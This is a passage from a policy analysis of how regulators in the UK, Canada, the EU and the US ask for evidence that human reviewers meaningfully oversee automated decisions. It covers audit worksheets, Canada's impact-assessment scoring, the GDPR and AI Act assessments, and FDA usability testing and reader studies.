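The ICO has been more specific about evidence in the material it wrote for audits. Its public toolkit includes a page on reviewers, *Human review*, which separates "ways to meet our expectations" from "options to consider". The ICO has also released an internal worksheet for its auditors in response to a request. In the covering letter, the ICO calls the worksheet a working document and explains that its ratings come from a trial of the worksheet, not from a real audit.

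| Evidence | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement before the decision takes effect | Draft guidance | "Must" |
| A record of how the person was involved | Draft guidance | "Should" |
| A log of overridden outputs, with reasons | Public toolkit | A way to meet expectations |
| A manageable caseload for reviewers | Public toolkit | A way to meet expectations |
| An analysis of how long a meaningful review takes | Auditors' worksheet | Something for auditors to look for |
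| A check that reviewers decide a sample of cases correctly | Auditors' worksheet | Something for auditors to look for |
| "Mystery shopping" with misleading information | Public toolkit | An option to consider |
| Reports on mystery shopping and on tests of human review | Auditors' worksheet | Suggested evidence |

The worksheet calls for more evidence of reviewers' performance than either public document does. An auditor using it would try to find out whether reviewers reach the right decision, and it has columns for findings from documents, interviews and testing. Employers that read only the public toolkit could reasonably conclude that testing their reviewers is optional.

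A log of overrides also needs a record of the outputs that reviewers accepted. If a log contains 30 overrides, managers changed half of the results if they looked at 60 applications, but only one in 300 if they were responsible for 9,000. A second passage in the toolkit expects organisations to log human review decisions, *including* those that challenge or override the system. On a natural reading, that means logging accepted outputs too.

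In 2019, the ICO was already advising that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The second condition matters because frequent agreement alone does not prove rubber-stamping. An employer that had followed this advice would probably have found the unread red applications before the ICO did.

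Mystery shopping, like the forced-error test in the Spanish guide, checks whether reviewers disagree with the system when they should. In recruitment, the result depends on where the employer plants the errors. Suppose an employer creates 20 weak applications that the tool labels green and 20 strong ones that it labels red. Managers who read the green applications carefully but open almost none of the red ones might catch 18 of the weak applications and only 1 of the strong ones. If the employer had planted errors only among the green applications, it would report a 90% success rate and miss the problem that the ICO found.

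### Why 84% of organisations say they check

With the guidance, the ICO published a third document, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment that estimates the guidance's costs and benefits. It cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight.

These figures do not necessarily conflict with the review, because the survey covered AI in general, and the ICO notes that not all AI use involves automated decisions about people. For example, a company that corrects marketing emails drafted by its software can truthfully say that it checks outputs.

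The answers are also self-reported, and the survey figures describe whole organisations, whereas the law concerns individual decisions. In the example above, managers opened 1,940 of 9,000 applications. Their company could truthfully report significant checking, even though the managers opened very few of the applications that the tool had marked for rejection.

The same problem affects estimates of how common automated decisions are. In the ICO's document, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO says that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that solely automated decisions are rare because many systems retain some human involvement. The recruitment review undermines that inference, because most of the employers in it also thought they were using decision support,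 and the ICO concluded from their practices that they were not.

Other surveys use the terms differently, so their figures are not comparable with the 84%. The ICO's document reports that 55% of AI applications in UK financial firms involve automated decision-making but only 2% of the automated uses are fully autonomous, which makes sense only if the survey counted decisions with some human involvement as automated. In a survey of 1,000 recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

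A survey could get closer to the legal question by asking employers what share of last month's rejected applications a person had read. Many employers would have to check their logs to answer, and some would not have kept any.

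## Impact assessments in Canada and the EU

Before a Canadian federal department uses software to make or support decisions about people, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The department describes its own safeguards, much like the organisations in the British survey, but its answers also produce a score. A higher score brings more requirements, and above a certain level a person must make the final decision. EU law requires two kinds of written assessment for similar systems, and neither produces a score.

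Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the federal administration, set these rules in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers partly automated decision-making, including cases where an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore cannot exempt itself by exaggerating what its officers do, whereas an organisation can avoid the main rule in Article 22 of the GDPR by showing that a person really took part.

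A Canadian government department can avoid the impact assessment questionnaire if its software neither makes nor recommends a decision. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), for example, has a tool that assigns study permit applications to officers based on each file's properties. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* says the tool does not require an assessment. But sorting can influence decisions if officers read a file more suspiciously because of the group it was placed in.

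### The score and the four levels

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (28 May 2026). The risk questions cover topics such as how long a decision's effects last and what personal information the software uses. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

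The risk points add up to the raw impact score. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from that score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
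| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |
| Approval before use | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

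The score ranges are current, but the duties come from an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. According to the 2026 page, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level, but the page does not repeat the exact duties.

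Even at Level IV, that earlier version requires a department to have a way to verify that its officers finished the training course, but not to check whether they can spot a wrong recommendation.

Departments score themselves and do not attach evidence to their answers, though they should be ready to provide documents on request. The instructions tell them to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions it can understate the risk. A department that followed the instructions literally and did not know how long the harm from a wrong decision would last would select the option for brief effects, which would lower its score.

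The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show a low score for employment insurance software, with 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had maximums of 126 and 46, which would make these scores about 24% and 63%. The department therefore got no deduction, but the system was at Level I without one and needed no peer review. According to the assessment, officers recalculate a file if the client makes an inquiry, which helps only clients who suspect a mistake.

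### The questions on human oversight

The table below paraphrases the questions most relevant to reviewers from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). That document dates from the spring before the revised questionnaire came out.

| Question | What a truthful "yes" establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the audit trail capture everything the system recommended or decided? | The original output is available | Whether an officer considered it |
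| Is there a process for logging overrides? | Someone can count the changes | How many there were, and whether they were right |
| Does the audit trail show who the authorised decision-maker is? | A particular person was responsible | What that person did |
| Are there processes to keep decision-makers impartial and ethical in using the system? | The department has some procedure | Whether officers follow it |
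| Has the department provided training on appropriate use and automation bias? | Training took place | Whether officers decide differently because of it |

The first two questions are useful because a department that truthfully answers "yes" to both can calculate how often officers change the software's output. Employers that use hiring software under the EU's AI Act may not have the records to do this. The question on automation bias is a late addition. It does not appear in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), an autumn draft that already included the override log.

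Neither version of the questionnaire includes a question on whether officers can override the system. The earlier directive separately required departments to allow human intervention "when appropriate", but meeting that requirement earns no points in either version. A department could in principle answer "yes" to the question about an override log even if its officers need a supervisor's permission for every override.

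No question in the questionnaire requires the department to report the results of human review, such as the number of overrides or the share of known errors that officers caught. For the software, however, the department must report whether it found differences in performance between groups of clients, for example by age or language, and whether any difference was justified. It answers these questions once the system is ready for use. The questionnaire could easily include a similar question about officers.

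The 2025 text does not give the points for individual answers. Published results from an earlier version do, such as PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, which covers a prototype assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases, but those points may not apply to the new version. The totals allow a rough estimate, since the 37 questions on risk reduction are worth 67 points in total, an average of 1.8 each.

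A department needs 62 of the 77 mitigation points to reach the 80% required for the deduction, so it can lose 15. If the last four questions in the table carry average weight, they are worth about 7 points together. A department could then answer "no" to all four, with no override log and no training on automation bias, and still qualify through its points for privacy, data quality and consultation.

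### How a deduction can remove the human decision

Suppose a department wants to use software to decide whether people should keep a disability benefit. It gets 93 of the 169 risk points, or 55%, which puts the system at Level III. It also gets 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%, so the deduction applies:

55% × (1 − 0.15) = 46.75%

The system drops to Level II. The rule could also mean subtracting 15 percentage points, but the resulting 40% would still be Level II. Under the duties in the first table, the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. With 61 mitigation points, or 79.2%, the system would have stayed at Level III, so a single point can determine whether a person is legally required to make the final decision about someone's benefit.

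The deduction can lower the level only when the raw score is just above a boundary. Raw scores from 51% to almost 59% drop from Level III to Level II, because 50% divided by 0.85 is 58.8%. The same happens at the other two boundaries, with different consequences under the duties described earlier.

| Raw score | After the deduction | Change of level | Main duties that fall away |
|---|---|---|---|
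| 28% | 23.8% | II to I | Peer review |
| 55% | 46.75% | III to II | A human final decision, training courses, approval by the head of the department |
| 80% | 68% | IV to III | Treasury Board approval, a second expert, recurring training |

Some of the points that count toward the deduction are for measures that depend on having officers. An override log and training on automation bias are useless if the software decides alone and nobody reviews its output. A department could therefore use points for supporting human reviewers to qualify for a level that doesn't require any. One can still defend the deduction as a reward for reducing risk, since earning 80% of the points takes real work, the lower level sets only a minimum, and a department may keep its officers anyway.

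The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says that carrying out the duties attached to a level does not change the level, so a department at Level III can't appoint a human decision-maker and then claim to be at Level II. It has to complete a new assessment with updated information about the project, but that assessment would use the same scoring rules.

A simple correction would be to base the human-decision duty on the raw score, before the deduction. The disability benefit would then keep its human decision-maker, and the department would still have lighter duties on training and approval.

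### The visitor visa triage assessment

Published documents on IRCC's visitor visa system show what the Canadian process reveals about officers' work. IRCC began using advanced analytics in 2018 to sort online applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated the China and India models and added a third for the rest of the world, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a briefing note for the minister.

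To get a visa, an applicant must be eligible, for example by having enough money for the trip, and admissible, which excludes people who pose a security risk, among others. The software can automatically approve eligibility for routine applications, and an officer then assesses admissibility and makes the final decision. As an example of routine applicants, IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, cites certain people whom Canada approved for a visit in the past ten years. The software sorts the other applications by complexity and sends them to officers.

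An officer makes the final decision on every application but may not have assessed all of it. If 10,000 people apply and the software approves eligibility for 4,000 of them, IRCC could report that officers made all 10,000 final decisions, although they assessed eligibility in only 6,000 cases.

This arrangement is much less worrying for applicants than the British hiring tools, whose low scores often led to rejections that nobody had examined. The visa software approves eligibility and leaves possible refusals to officers. A wrong automatic approval helps the applicant, though it may be a problem for the government. The main risk for applicants comes from the sorting, because an officer may look harder for reasons to refuse a file that the software has labelled complex. A log of overrides would probably not show this, since the officer has no recommendation to override.

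IRCC could measure how sorting applications affects officers' decisions by mixing some straightforward applications in with the complex ones, without marking which is which. If officers refused 12% of the straightforward applications in the mixed group but only 4% of those in the routine pile, the sorting itself would be influencing decisions.

The assessment placed the system at Level II, according to IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question. The earlier directive did not require a human to make the final decision at that level. IRCC's officers make it anyway, but the directive does not require the department to prove that their decisions are more than a formality.

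IRCC released the detailed results on 21 January 2022, according to the Open Government Portal. The published package, described in IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), also includes a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research organisation. The council wrote the review in 2018, before the directive took effect, and IRCC acknowledges that the review doesn't cover everything in the directive. It also predates the 2022 versions of the models by more than three years, so it can't show how officers work with them.

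A newer review might not fill the gap. The earlier directive required experts to examine the automated system but did not expressly mention the people using it, and a department could publish either the full review or a plain-language summary. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for a related tool, which sorts applications from visitors who want to extend their stay, includes only an executive summary of the review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had discussed weaknesses in peer review and in the timing of publication.

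The system on IRCC's list with the least human involvement has no impact assessment. It approves eligibility and admissibility for some electronic travel authorisations, which many visitors need before they fly to Canada, and makes the final decision without an officer. IRCC states that it did not have to assess the tool because the tool predates the requirement.

Older assessments can also make it hard for an auditor to know whom to ask. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), which covers the sorting of work permit applications made inside Canada, lists the respondent as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC", with no job title. The 2025 questionnaire has a field for the name of the senior official responsible for the programme, which would give an auditor a contact but proves nothing about the officers' work.

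### The two assessments in EU law

The data protection impact assessment, under Article 35 of the GDPR, is the older of the two European assessments. A controller must carry one out before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. The article expressly includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An office whose caseworkers review every recommendation normally still needs the assessment, because Article 22's requirement that decisions be solely automated does not apply here.

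The controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate and what risks it poses, and set out the measures planned to address those risks. Human oversight is one such measure. The Article 29 Working Party wanted the assessment to record how far people are involved and at what stage, but Article 35 does not require a test of what their involvement achieves.

Article 27 of the AI Act introduces a duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment for public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use high-risk AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private company that uses software to rank job applicants will usually not have to do one. For uses in Annex III, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 with the other high-risk rules.

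The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they could suffer. It must also describe how it implements the human oversight measures in the provider's instructions, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, using a template questionnaire that the EU's AI Office has to develop.

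Suppose the housing benefits office writes that "trained caseworkers will review all recommendations in accordance with the instructions". That describes how the office implements oversight, but it is almost useless. The office could instead write that six caseworkers will each review no more than 40 applications a day, that they can change a result without permission, and that a colleague will decide 50 cases a month again without seeing the recommendation. An inspector could later check every part of the second description. The template will probably affect which kind of description deployers submit more than the article itself will.

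| | Canada's questionnaire | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who completes it | Federal department | Controller | Certain deployers |
| When | At the start of design and again before use | Before the processing | Before the first use |
| Human oversight | Mostly yes-or-no questions | One of the measures against risk | A description of how the deployer implements it |
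| Who receives it | The public | The authority in some cases, for example if a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority |
| Test results for reviewers | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The AI Act treats the fundamental rights assessment as a complement to the data protection assessment, and a deployer can reuse the latter where it already covers the same points. In similar cases, the deployer can also rely on earlier fundamental rights assessments or on the provider's. This saves small offices a lot of work, but it also makes it easy for twenty cities to submit the same paragraph about caseworkers, even if one city allows ten minutes per file and another allows two.

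All three assessments can change after the system goes into use. Canadian departments must review theirs on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change. Under Article 27, the deployer must update information that is no longer correct, so the benefits office would have to amend its description if it raised the daily limit from 40 files to 80. Article 35 is the most explicit about practice, requiring the controller to review whether it is processing data in accordance with its assessment where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. An authority could reasonably ask for the records of that review, because the controller can't do it properly just by rereading its own plan.

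### Whether completed assessments match practice

Inspections and inquiries in other countries give some reason to distrust these assessments. The Dutch tax administration had no data protection assessment for most of its selection tools, Foodinho's risk document had "N/A" where the safeguards should have been listed, and many British employers' assessments fell below the legal minimum. Mostly, these organisations failed to complete the document, but even a complete and careful assessment could be wrong about what reviewers do.

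Evidence on the quality of Canada's impact assessments is limited. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, an official at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledged that completed assessments vary in quality. Departments did not have to work with his team to complete them. A department can therefore misunderstand a question and publish a wrong answer that no specialist has checked, although the legal and privacy staff it must consult may notice some mistakes.

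Researchers have studied other kinds of government impact assessment for much longer. The Scottish Government's literature review, *Impact assessment in governments*, covers assessments of new regulations and of effects on health and the environment. Much of this research suggests that officials often do the minimum and that the assessments do not achieve their aims, though the review cautions that peer-reviewed literature tends to be more critical. Assessing a new regulation also differs from assessing an automated decision system because it involves no caseworkers or override log. But in both cases, officials under pressure to finish a project have the same reason to write as little as possible.

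An auditor could easily test the Canadian answers by taking 30 published assessments with a "yes" for the override log and asking each department for last month's entries. If 12 departments had no log, the answers would be unreliable. If all 30 had a log but 20 of the logs were empty, the answers would be true, but the auditor would still have to find out whether officers had agreed with the software every time or had stopped checking it.

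Canada could collect such results without a separate reporting system, because departments already have to review their assessments. The earlier directive also required them to monitor outcomes and publish information on how effective their systems were. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat could add three numbers to each scheduled review: how many outputs officers reviewed, how many they changed, and how many errors they caught in a test with known answers.

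### The defence that assessments improve the design

Supporters can fairly reply that an impact assessment is mainly meant to make people think before they build. Canadian departments first complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when its questions are about plans, such as whether there will be a process for logging overrides. A team that reads this question early can add the necessary fields to its database in an afternoon. If it doesn't think of the log until two years later, it can't recover decisions the software never recorded.

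In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), people who helped develop a template expected to use it to guide the design of AI systems as well as to demonstrate compliance before launch. Their expectations do not establish that teams using one build systems with better human oversight.

The defence also depends on timing. The Scottish Government's review includes several studies in which officials started their assessments too late. The OECD, for instance, found that Dutch officials tended to complete the template for assessing regulations late in the process, when they had little room to consider alternatives. A team that opens the Canadian questionnaire after buying the software has the same problem, because it may be able to add a training course but not a missing log.

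The Canadian procedure could provide much better evidence on this point. Departments complete the questionnaire again before launch, to confirm that the answers match the system they built. If a department planned no override log in the first version but has one in the second, the questionnaire may well have improved the design. However, departments have to publish only the final results, so outsiders usually can't compare the two. Publishing both versions would let researchers count the safeguards that departments added and those they promised but later dropped.

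## Medical devices: where regulators ask for performance evidence

Before a company can sell American hospitals an infusion pump with a new control screen, it usually has to test the pump by watching nurses use it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, expects to see the results of this test, which it calls human factors validation. A Canadian department, by contrast, can complete its impact assessment without testing any officers.

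An infusion pump delivers drugs into a patient's vein. If a nurse enters 50 instead of 5.0, the pump can work correctly and still kill the patient. Engineers call this a "use error". CENELEC's *Medical devices* (2015), the European edition of the standard IEC 62366-1, uses that term instead of "user error" because the cause is much more often a badly designed screen or control than a careless person.

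### How human factors validation works

The method comes from FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in 2026, but its core expectations for the test have not changed, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). The consultancy Research Collective lists changes including new definitions, a shorter documentation section and the removal of a report template. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another method that satisfies the law.

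The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if the user does them wrongly or not at all. It selects them by the severity of the harm rather than the likelihood of a use error, because that likelihood is very hard to estimate and many errors are found only by watching people use the device.

The manufacturer then recruits test participants who resemble the real users. Its own employees don't qualify, except in rare cases such as specialised service staff. The FDA expects at least 15 participants from each distinct user group, so a pump for both nurses and patients at home needs at least 30. If some likely users have eyesight damaged by diabetes, the test should include people with poor eyesight.

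Participants use the final version of the device in realistic conditions, which may mean dim light, several alarms at once and interruptions. They receive the training real users would get, then wait an hour or even several days before the test, because people forget. The manual is available if it would be in practice, but nobody tells them to open it. The manufacturer may not ask them to think aloud, since nurses don't normally do so.

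Observers record errors and "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm. They ask questions to test knowledge they can't observe, such as whether a nurse knows when not to use the device. Afterwards they interview each participant about what went wrong. The interviews can't replace the observations, because participants may make several errors without noticing any.

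Finally, the manufacturer looks for the cause of each serious error. In one of the FDA's invented examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. The on-screen options confused them, and two participants who made no error mention the same problem. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and no one makes the error.

The FDA accepts a manufacturer's promise of "additional training" or rewritten instructions as an answer to such errors only with data showing that the change would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It doesn't accept a promise to fix the problem in the next version. By this standard, the Austrian employment service would have had to show that advisers judged cases differently after their training.

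The FDA can accept some remaining errors. In another invented example, several people skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood sugar test, although they have read the warning. One says, "That's just not how I do it." The FDA considers the remaining risk acceptable because a new design would probably not change the habit and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk of infection.

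In a third example, which is closer to the oversight of automated decisions, a user ignores a genuine warning that a device is overheating because the device has given so many false alarms. An inspector who checked only whether the device gave a warning would find nothing wrong. The manufacturer's options include reducing the false alarms, emphasising the warning in the manual and covering it in training, but it must test whichever it chooses.

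### The international standard

IEC 62366-1 describes a similar process for manufacturers worldwide. The manufacturer identifies situations in which a use error could cause harm, then evaluates the finished device in all of them or in the most serious ones. It must find the root cause of any error that could lead to harm. If it decides further improvement is impracticable, it must document why. IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), which incorporates an amendment, corrects inaccuracies without fundamentally changing the process.

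The clauses on evaluation set no minimum number of participants. For most of them, an assessor checks compliance by inspecting the manufacturer's usability file. Unlike the paperwork that other regulators accept, this file has to contain the results of the evaluation. AESIA's document list, for example, does not include evaluation results.

CENELEC explains that the standard does not cover clinical decision-making about the use of a device, and IEC's *Medical devices* (2007) already contained a similar exclusion. The explanation mainly concerns a doctor's decision to use a device for a particular procedure, but it also suggests that the standard was not meant to test medical judgement. A usability test can show that a doctor reads a risk score correctly and can find the button to dismiss it, without showing that she dismisses the right scores.

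In *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction*, researchers applied the standard to AI. They trained 22 intensive care nurses for 15 minutes each, waited 10 minutes and then had them work through predefined scenarios. The nurses also completed questionnaires on usability and satisfaction. The short wait made the training easier to remember than it would be weeks later on a ward. Task completion and satisfaction also don't show whether a nurse would trust a wrong prediction.

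### Why 15 people, and what the number can prove

The FDA bases its minimum sample size on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, in which 60 people with different levels of experience used the same software. Faulkner's results suggested that a sample of 15 would find at least 90% of the known problems, and 97% on average. Samples of five found 86% on average but only 55% in the worst case. Increasing the sample from 15 to 30 added less than two percentage points to the average.

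The FDA admits that no formula gives the correct number for a particular device, because people differ in how likely they are to run into a problem. Still, a simple formula explains why 15 is a reasonable minimum. If a share *p* of users would make a certain error, and participants behave independently, the chance that at least one of *n* participants makes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance of seeing it with 5 participants | Chance of seeing it with 15 participants |
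|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | 99% |
| 15% | 56% | 91% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% |

IEC TR 62366-2, the technical report that accompanies the standard, uses the same reasoning. *Enhancing the Usability of Patient Monitoring Devices in Intensive Care Units* cites it for the figures in the first row, and *Usability Validation of an Integrated Hemodynamic and Pulmonary Monitoring System* cites it for the 91% figure and for a recommended minimum of 15 participants.

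The second of these studies recruited 15 professionals in total from critical care, anaesthesiology and emergency medicine. Fifteen is enough if they all use the monitor the same way. If emergency doctors use it differently and only five of them took part, the test had roughly an even chance of revealing an error that 15% of emergency doctors would make. This is why the FDA counts participants separately for each distinct group of users.

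Suppose none of the 15 participants makes an error. The manufacturer might want to claim that the device is almost free of use errors, but the test can't support that. The highest error rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* for which 15 error-free participants would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%

Nearly one user in five might therefore make the error. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, the manufacturer would need 59 participants with no errors, and to show that it is below 1%, 299. If a hospital programmes its pumps 500 times a day, even an error rate of 1% per use means five errors a day.

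The FDA describes the method as mainly qualitative. It is meant to find and improve the part of the screen that causes trouble, not to estimate how often an error occurs or apply a numerical pass mark. Undated slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give a practical reason for avoiding pass marks. Manufacturers had tried to game them by reporting that they beat a target, such as 90% of new users programming a pump in under five minutes, without explaining the risk from the failures they saw.

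The benefits office in the Spanish example did much the same when its officials caught 34 of 40 planted errors, enough to meet its 80% target, and the manager reported a pass. An FDA reviewer would ask about the other six. If officials had missed all six because the screen hid the second page of the payslip, the office could fix the problem quickly.

Without a pass mark, the approach also gives reviewers a lot of discretion, and two reviewers could disagree about whether a manufacturer has explained an error well enough. An authority that wants to know how many families receive wrong decisions needs an error rate as well as the causes of the errors.

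### Reader studies

A pump test checks whether a nurse does what she intended. For software that marks suspected fractures on X-rays, it matters more whether the doctor reaches the right diagnosis. Companies test this with a reader study, in which several clinicians, called readers, interpret the same cases with and without the software.

In a common design, each reader reviews every case twice, once with the software and once without it, several weeks apart so that she is unlikely to remember the case. Half the readers may start with the software and half without it. The investigators know the right answer from a biopsy, later follow-up or a panel of specialists. They compare the readers' sensitivity and specificity with and without the software. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom readers identify, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom readers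 correctly clear.

In 2018 the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, software from the company Imagen that marks suspected wrist fractures on X-rays. Imagen had tested the software alone on 1,000 images and had also asked 24 clinicians to read 200 cases with and without it. According to the FDA's public summary, the clinicians' sensitivity rose from about 75% to 80% with the software, and their specificity from about 89% to 91%. The rise in specificity shows that they did not find more fractures simply by raising more false alarms.

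This resembles the recruiter trial that a hiring company could run. But an improvement in the average does not prove that clinicians catch the software's errors. Consider an invented study with 100 broken wrists, of which the software marks 90:

| | Fractures | Found without the software | Found with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks the fracture | 90 | 67 | 76 |
| Software misses the fracture | 10 | 8 | 5 |
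| Total | 100 | 75 | 81 |

Clinicians found six more fractures in total with the software, so patients benefit and a regulator could reasonably authorise it. But on the ten fractures that the software missed, clinicians did worse with it than without it. Human oversight matters most in such cases, and the total does not show how clinicians did on them. A regulator interested in oversight should therefore ask for separate results for the cases that the software got wrong, including healthy wrists that it marked as broken.

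Ten such fractures is also a very small sample. Adding readers would make the result for those ten more precise, but it would not show how clinicians respond to other kinds of error. To learn that, the company would need to collect more cases that the software gets wrong, much as an office would need more planted errors.

As in the forced-error test, readers know they are being tested, and the mix of cases is not typical. Investigators often include a much higher proportion of diseased cases than a hospital would see, because otherwise they would need thousands of images.

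### When a test of the software alone is enough

Regulators don't always require a test with human readers, for example when software takes over the interpretation altogether. Also in 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and tells a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The main study compared the software's results with a reference diagnosis in 900 patients. It had no reader to test because no doctor at the clinic interprets the photograph, though someone still has to take a usable picture.

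A second case is software that only moves urgent scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. Companies usually test whether it picks the right scans and how quickly it reports them, assuming that the radiologist will read the others as carefully as before. But she may read unmarked scans less carefully, which is also a concern with Canada's sorting of visa applications.

The third case involves changes to existing products. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, explains the rules of thumb that the agency began using on 1 August 2026 to divide applications into three categories.

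| Category | Typical situation | What the manufacturer submits | The FDA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change to the user interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling | A conclusion and a short summary | A better algorithm for detecting lesions in the gut |
| 2 | No critical tasks are new or affected, or there are other good reasons not to submit a new test | A detailed justification | A larger reservoir for an implanted pump |
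| 3 | Critical tasks are involved, and the interface, its history or the existing safeguards call for new evidence | A full report with test results | A touchscreen in place of a monochrome display |

The categories determine what a manufacturer sends to the FDA. They do not exempt the manufacturer from considering users during development, and the FDA recommends keeping the records for every category.

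A better algorithm can change how doctors behave even if the screen looks the same, so the lesion example is sensible only if the question is whether doctors can operate the screen. Doctors had good reason to keep searching for lesions themselves if the old version missed one in five, but they may stop if the new version misses one in fifty, and then they would miss that lesion too. The Category 1 summary would not show this effect, though the FDA can still ask for evidence of clinical performance under other rules.

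### How European notified bodies treat usability evidence

In the EU, the *Medical Device Regulation* (2017) requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible. They must consider the device's ergonomics, the place where people will use it, and the users' knowledge, experience and training. The regulation does not prescribe a test with 15 people or a reader study. Manufacturers commonly use IEC 62366-1 to structure this work and put the results in the technical file.

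A notified body examines that file for most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. For many medium-risk devices, it reads only a representative sample of a manufacturer's files, so it may not see the usability results for every product. If it is not satisfied, it can ask for further evidence or tests. A reader study would normally appear in a different part of the file, the clinical evaluation, where the manufacturer shows that the device benefits patients as claimed.

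IEC 62366-1 does not fix the number of test participants, which gives manufacturers some freedom. In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, 12 nurses from two hospitals in Tianjin used a pump in a simulated intensive care unit while researchers counted near misses and failures. A notified body could not reject such a test under the standard merely for having fewer than 15 participants, but it could ask why the manufacturer departed from the accompanying technical report.

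Under IEC 62366-1, a device's usability is presumed acceptable with regard to safety if the manufacturer follows the standard's process, unless there is objective evidence to the contrary. This presumption comes from the standard itself and is separate from the legal presumption under the AI Act.

From 2 August 2028, high-risk medical AI must also meet the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act. The notified body will check compliance as part of the medical device procedure, and the manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation for both laws. The table gives an interpretation of how far the existing evidence would cover the five abilities in Article 14(4).

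| Ability | Usability test | Reader study |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice faults | Partly, through knowledge questions and simulated faults | Partly, through cases that the software gets wrong |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Hardly | Yes, if it reports those cases separately |
| Interpret the output correctly | Yes | Indirectly, through the diagnosis |
| Disregard or override the output | Yes, for the controls | Yes, for the judgement |
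| Stop the system safely | Yes | No |

A maker of medical AI is much better prepared than a hiring company to produce evidence that human oversight works, because it already has trained testers, a file for the results and an outside examiner. If the European Commission uses its power to limit Article 14 and treats usability rules as an equivalent safeguard, those rules will be adequate for screens and stop buttons, but they won't address automation bias, or over-reliance on the software, unless the Commission also requires evidence on what doctors do when the software is mistaken.

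### How far the method carries over to welfare, hiring and credit

Most of the procedure is not specific to medicine. A benefits office could list its critical tasks, such as noticing that the software has treated a monthly income as a weekly one before it refuses a family's claim. It could recruit caseworkers from several offices, give them the normal training, wait a few days, and then have them process applications amid the usual interruptions, such as phone calls. Observers could then ask caseworkers why they missed particular errors. The FDA's rule on training would also carry over, so a manager who found missed errors could not treat more training as a sufficient response.

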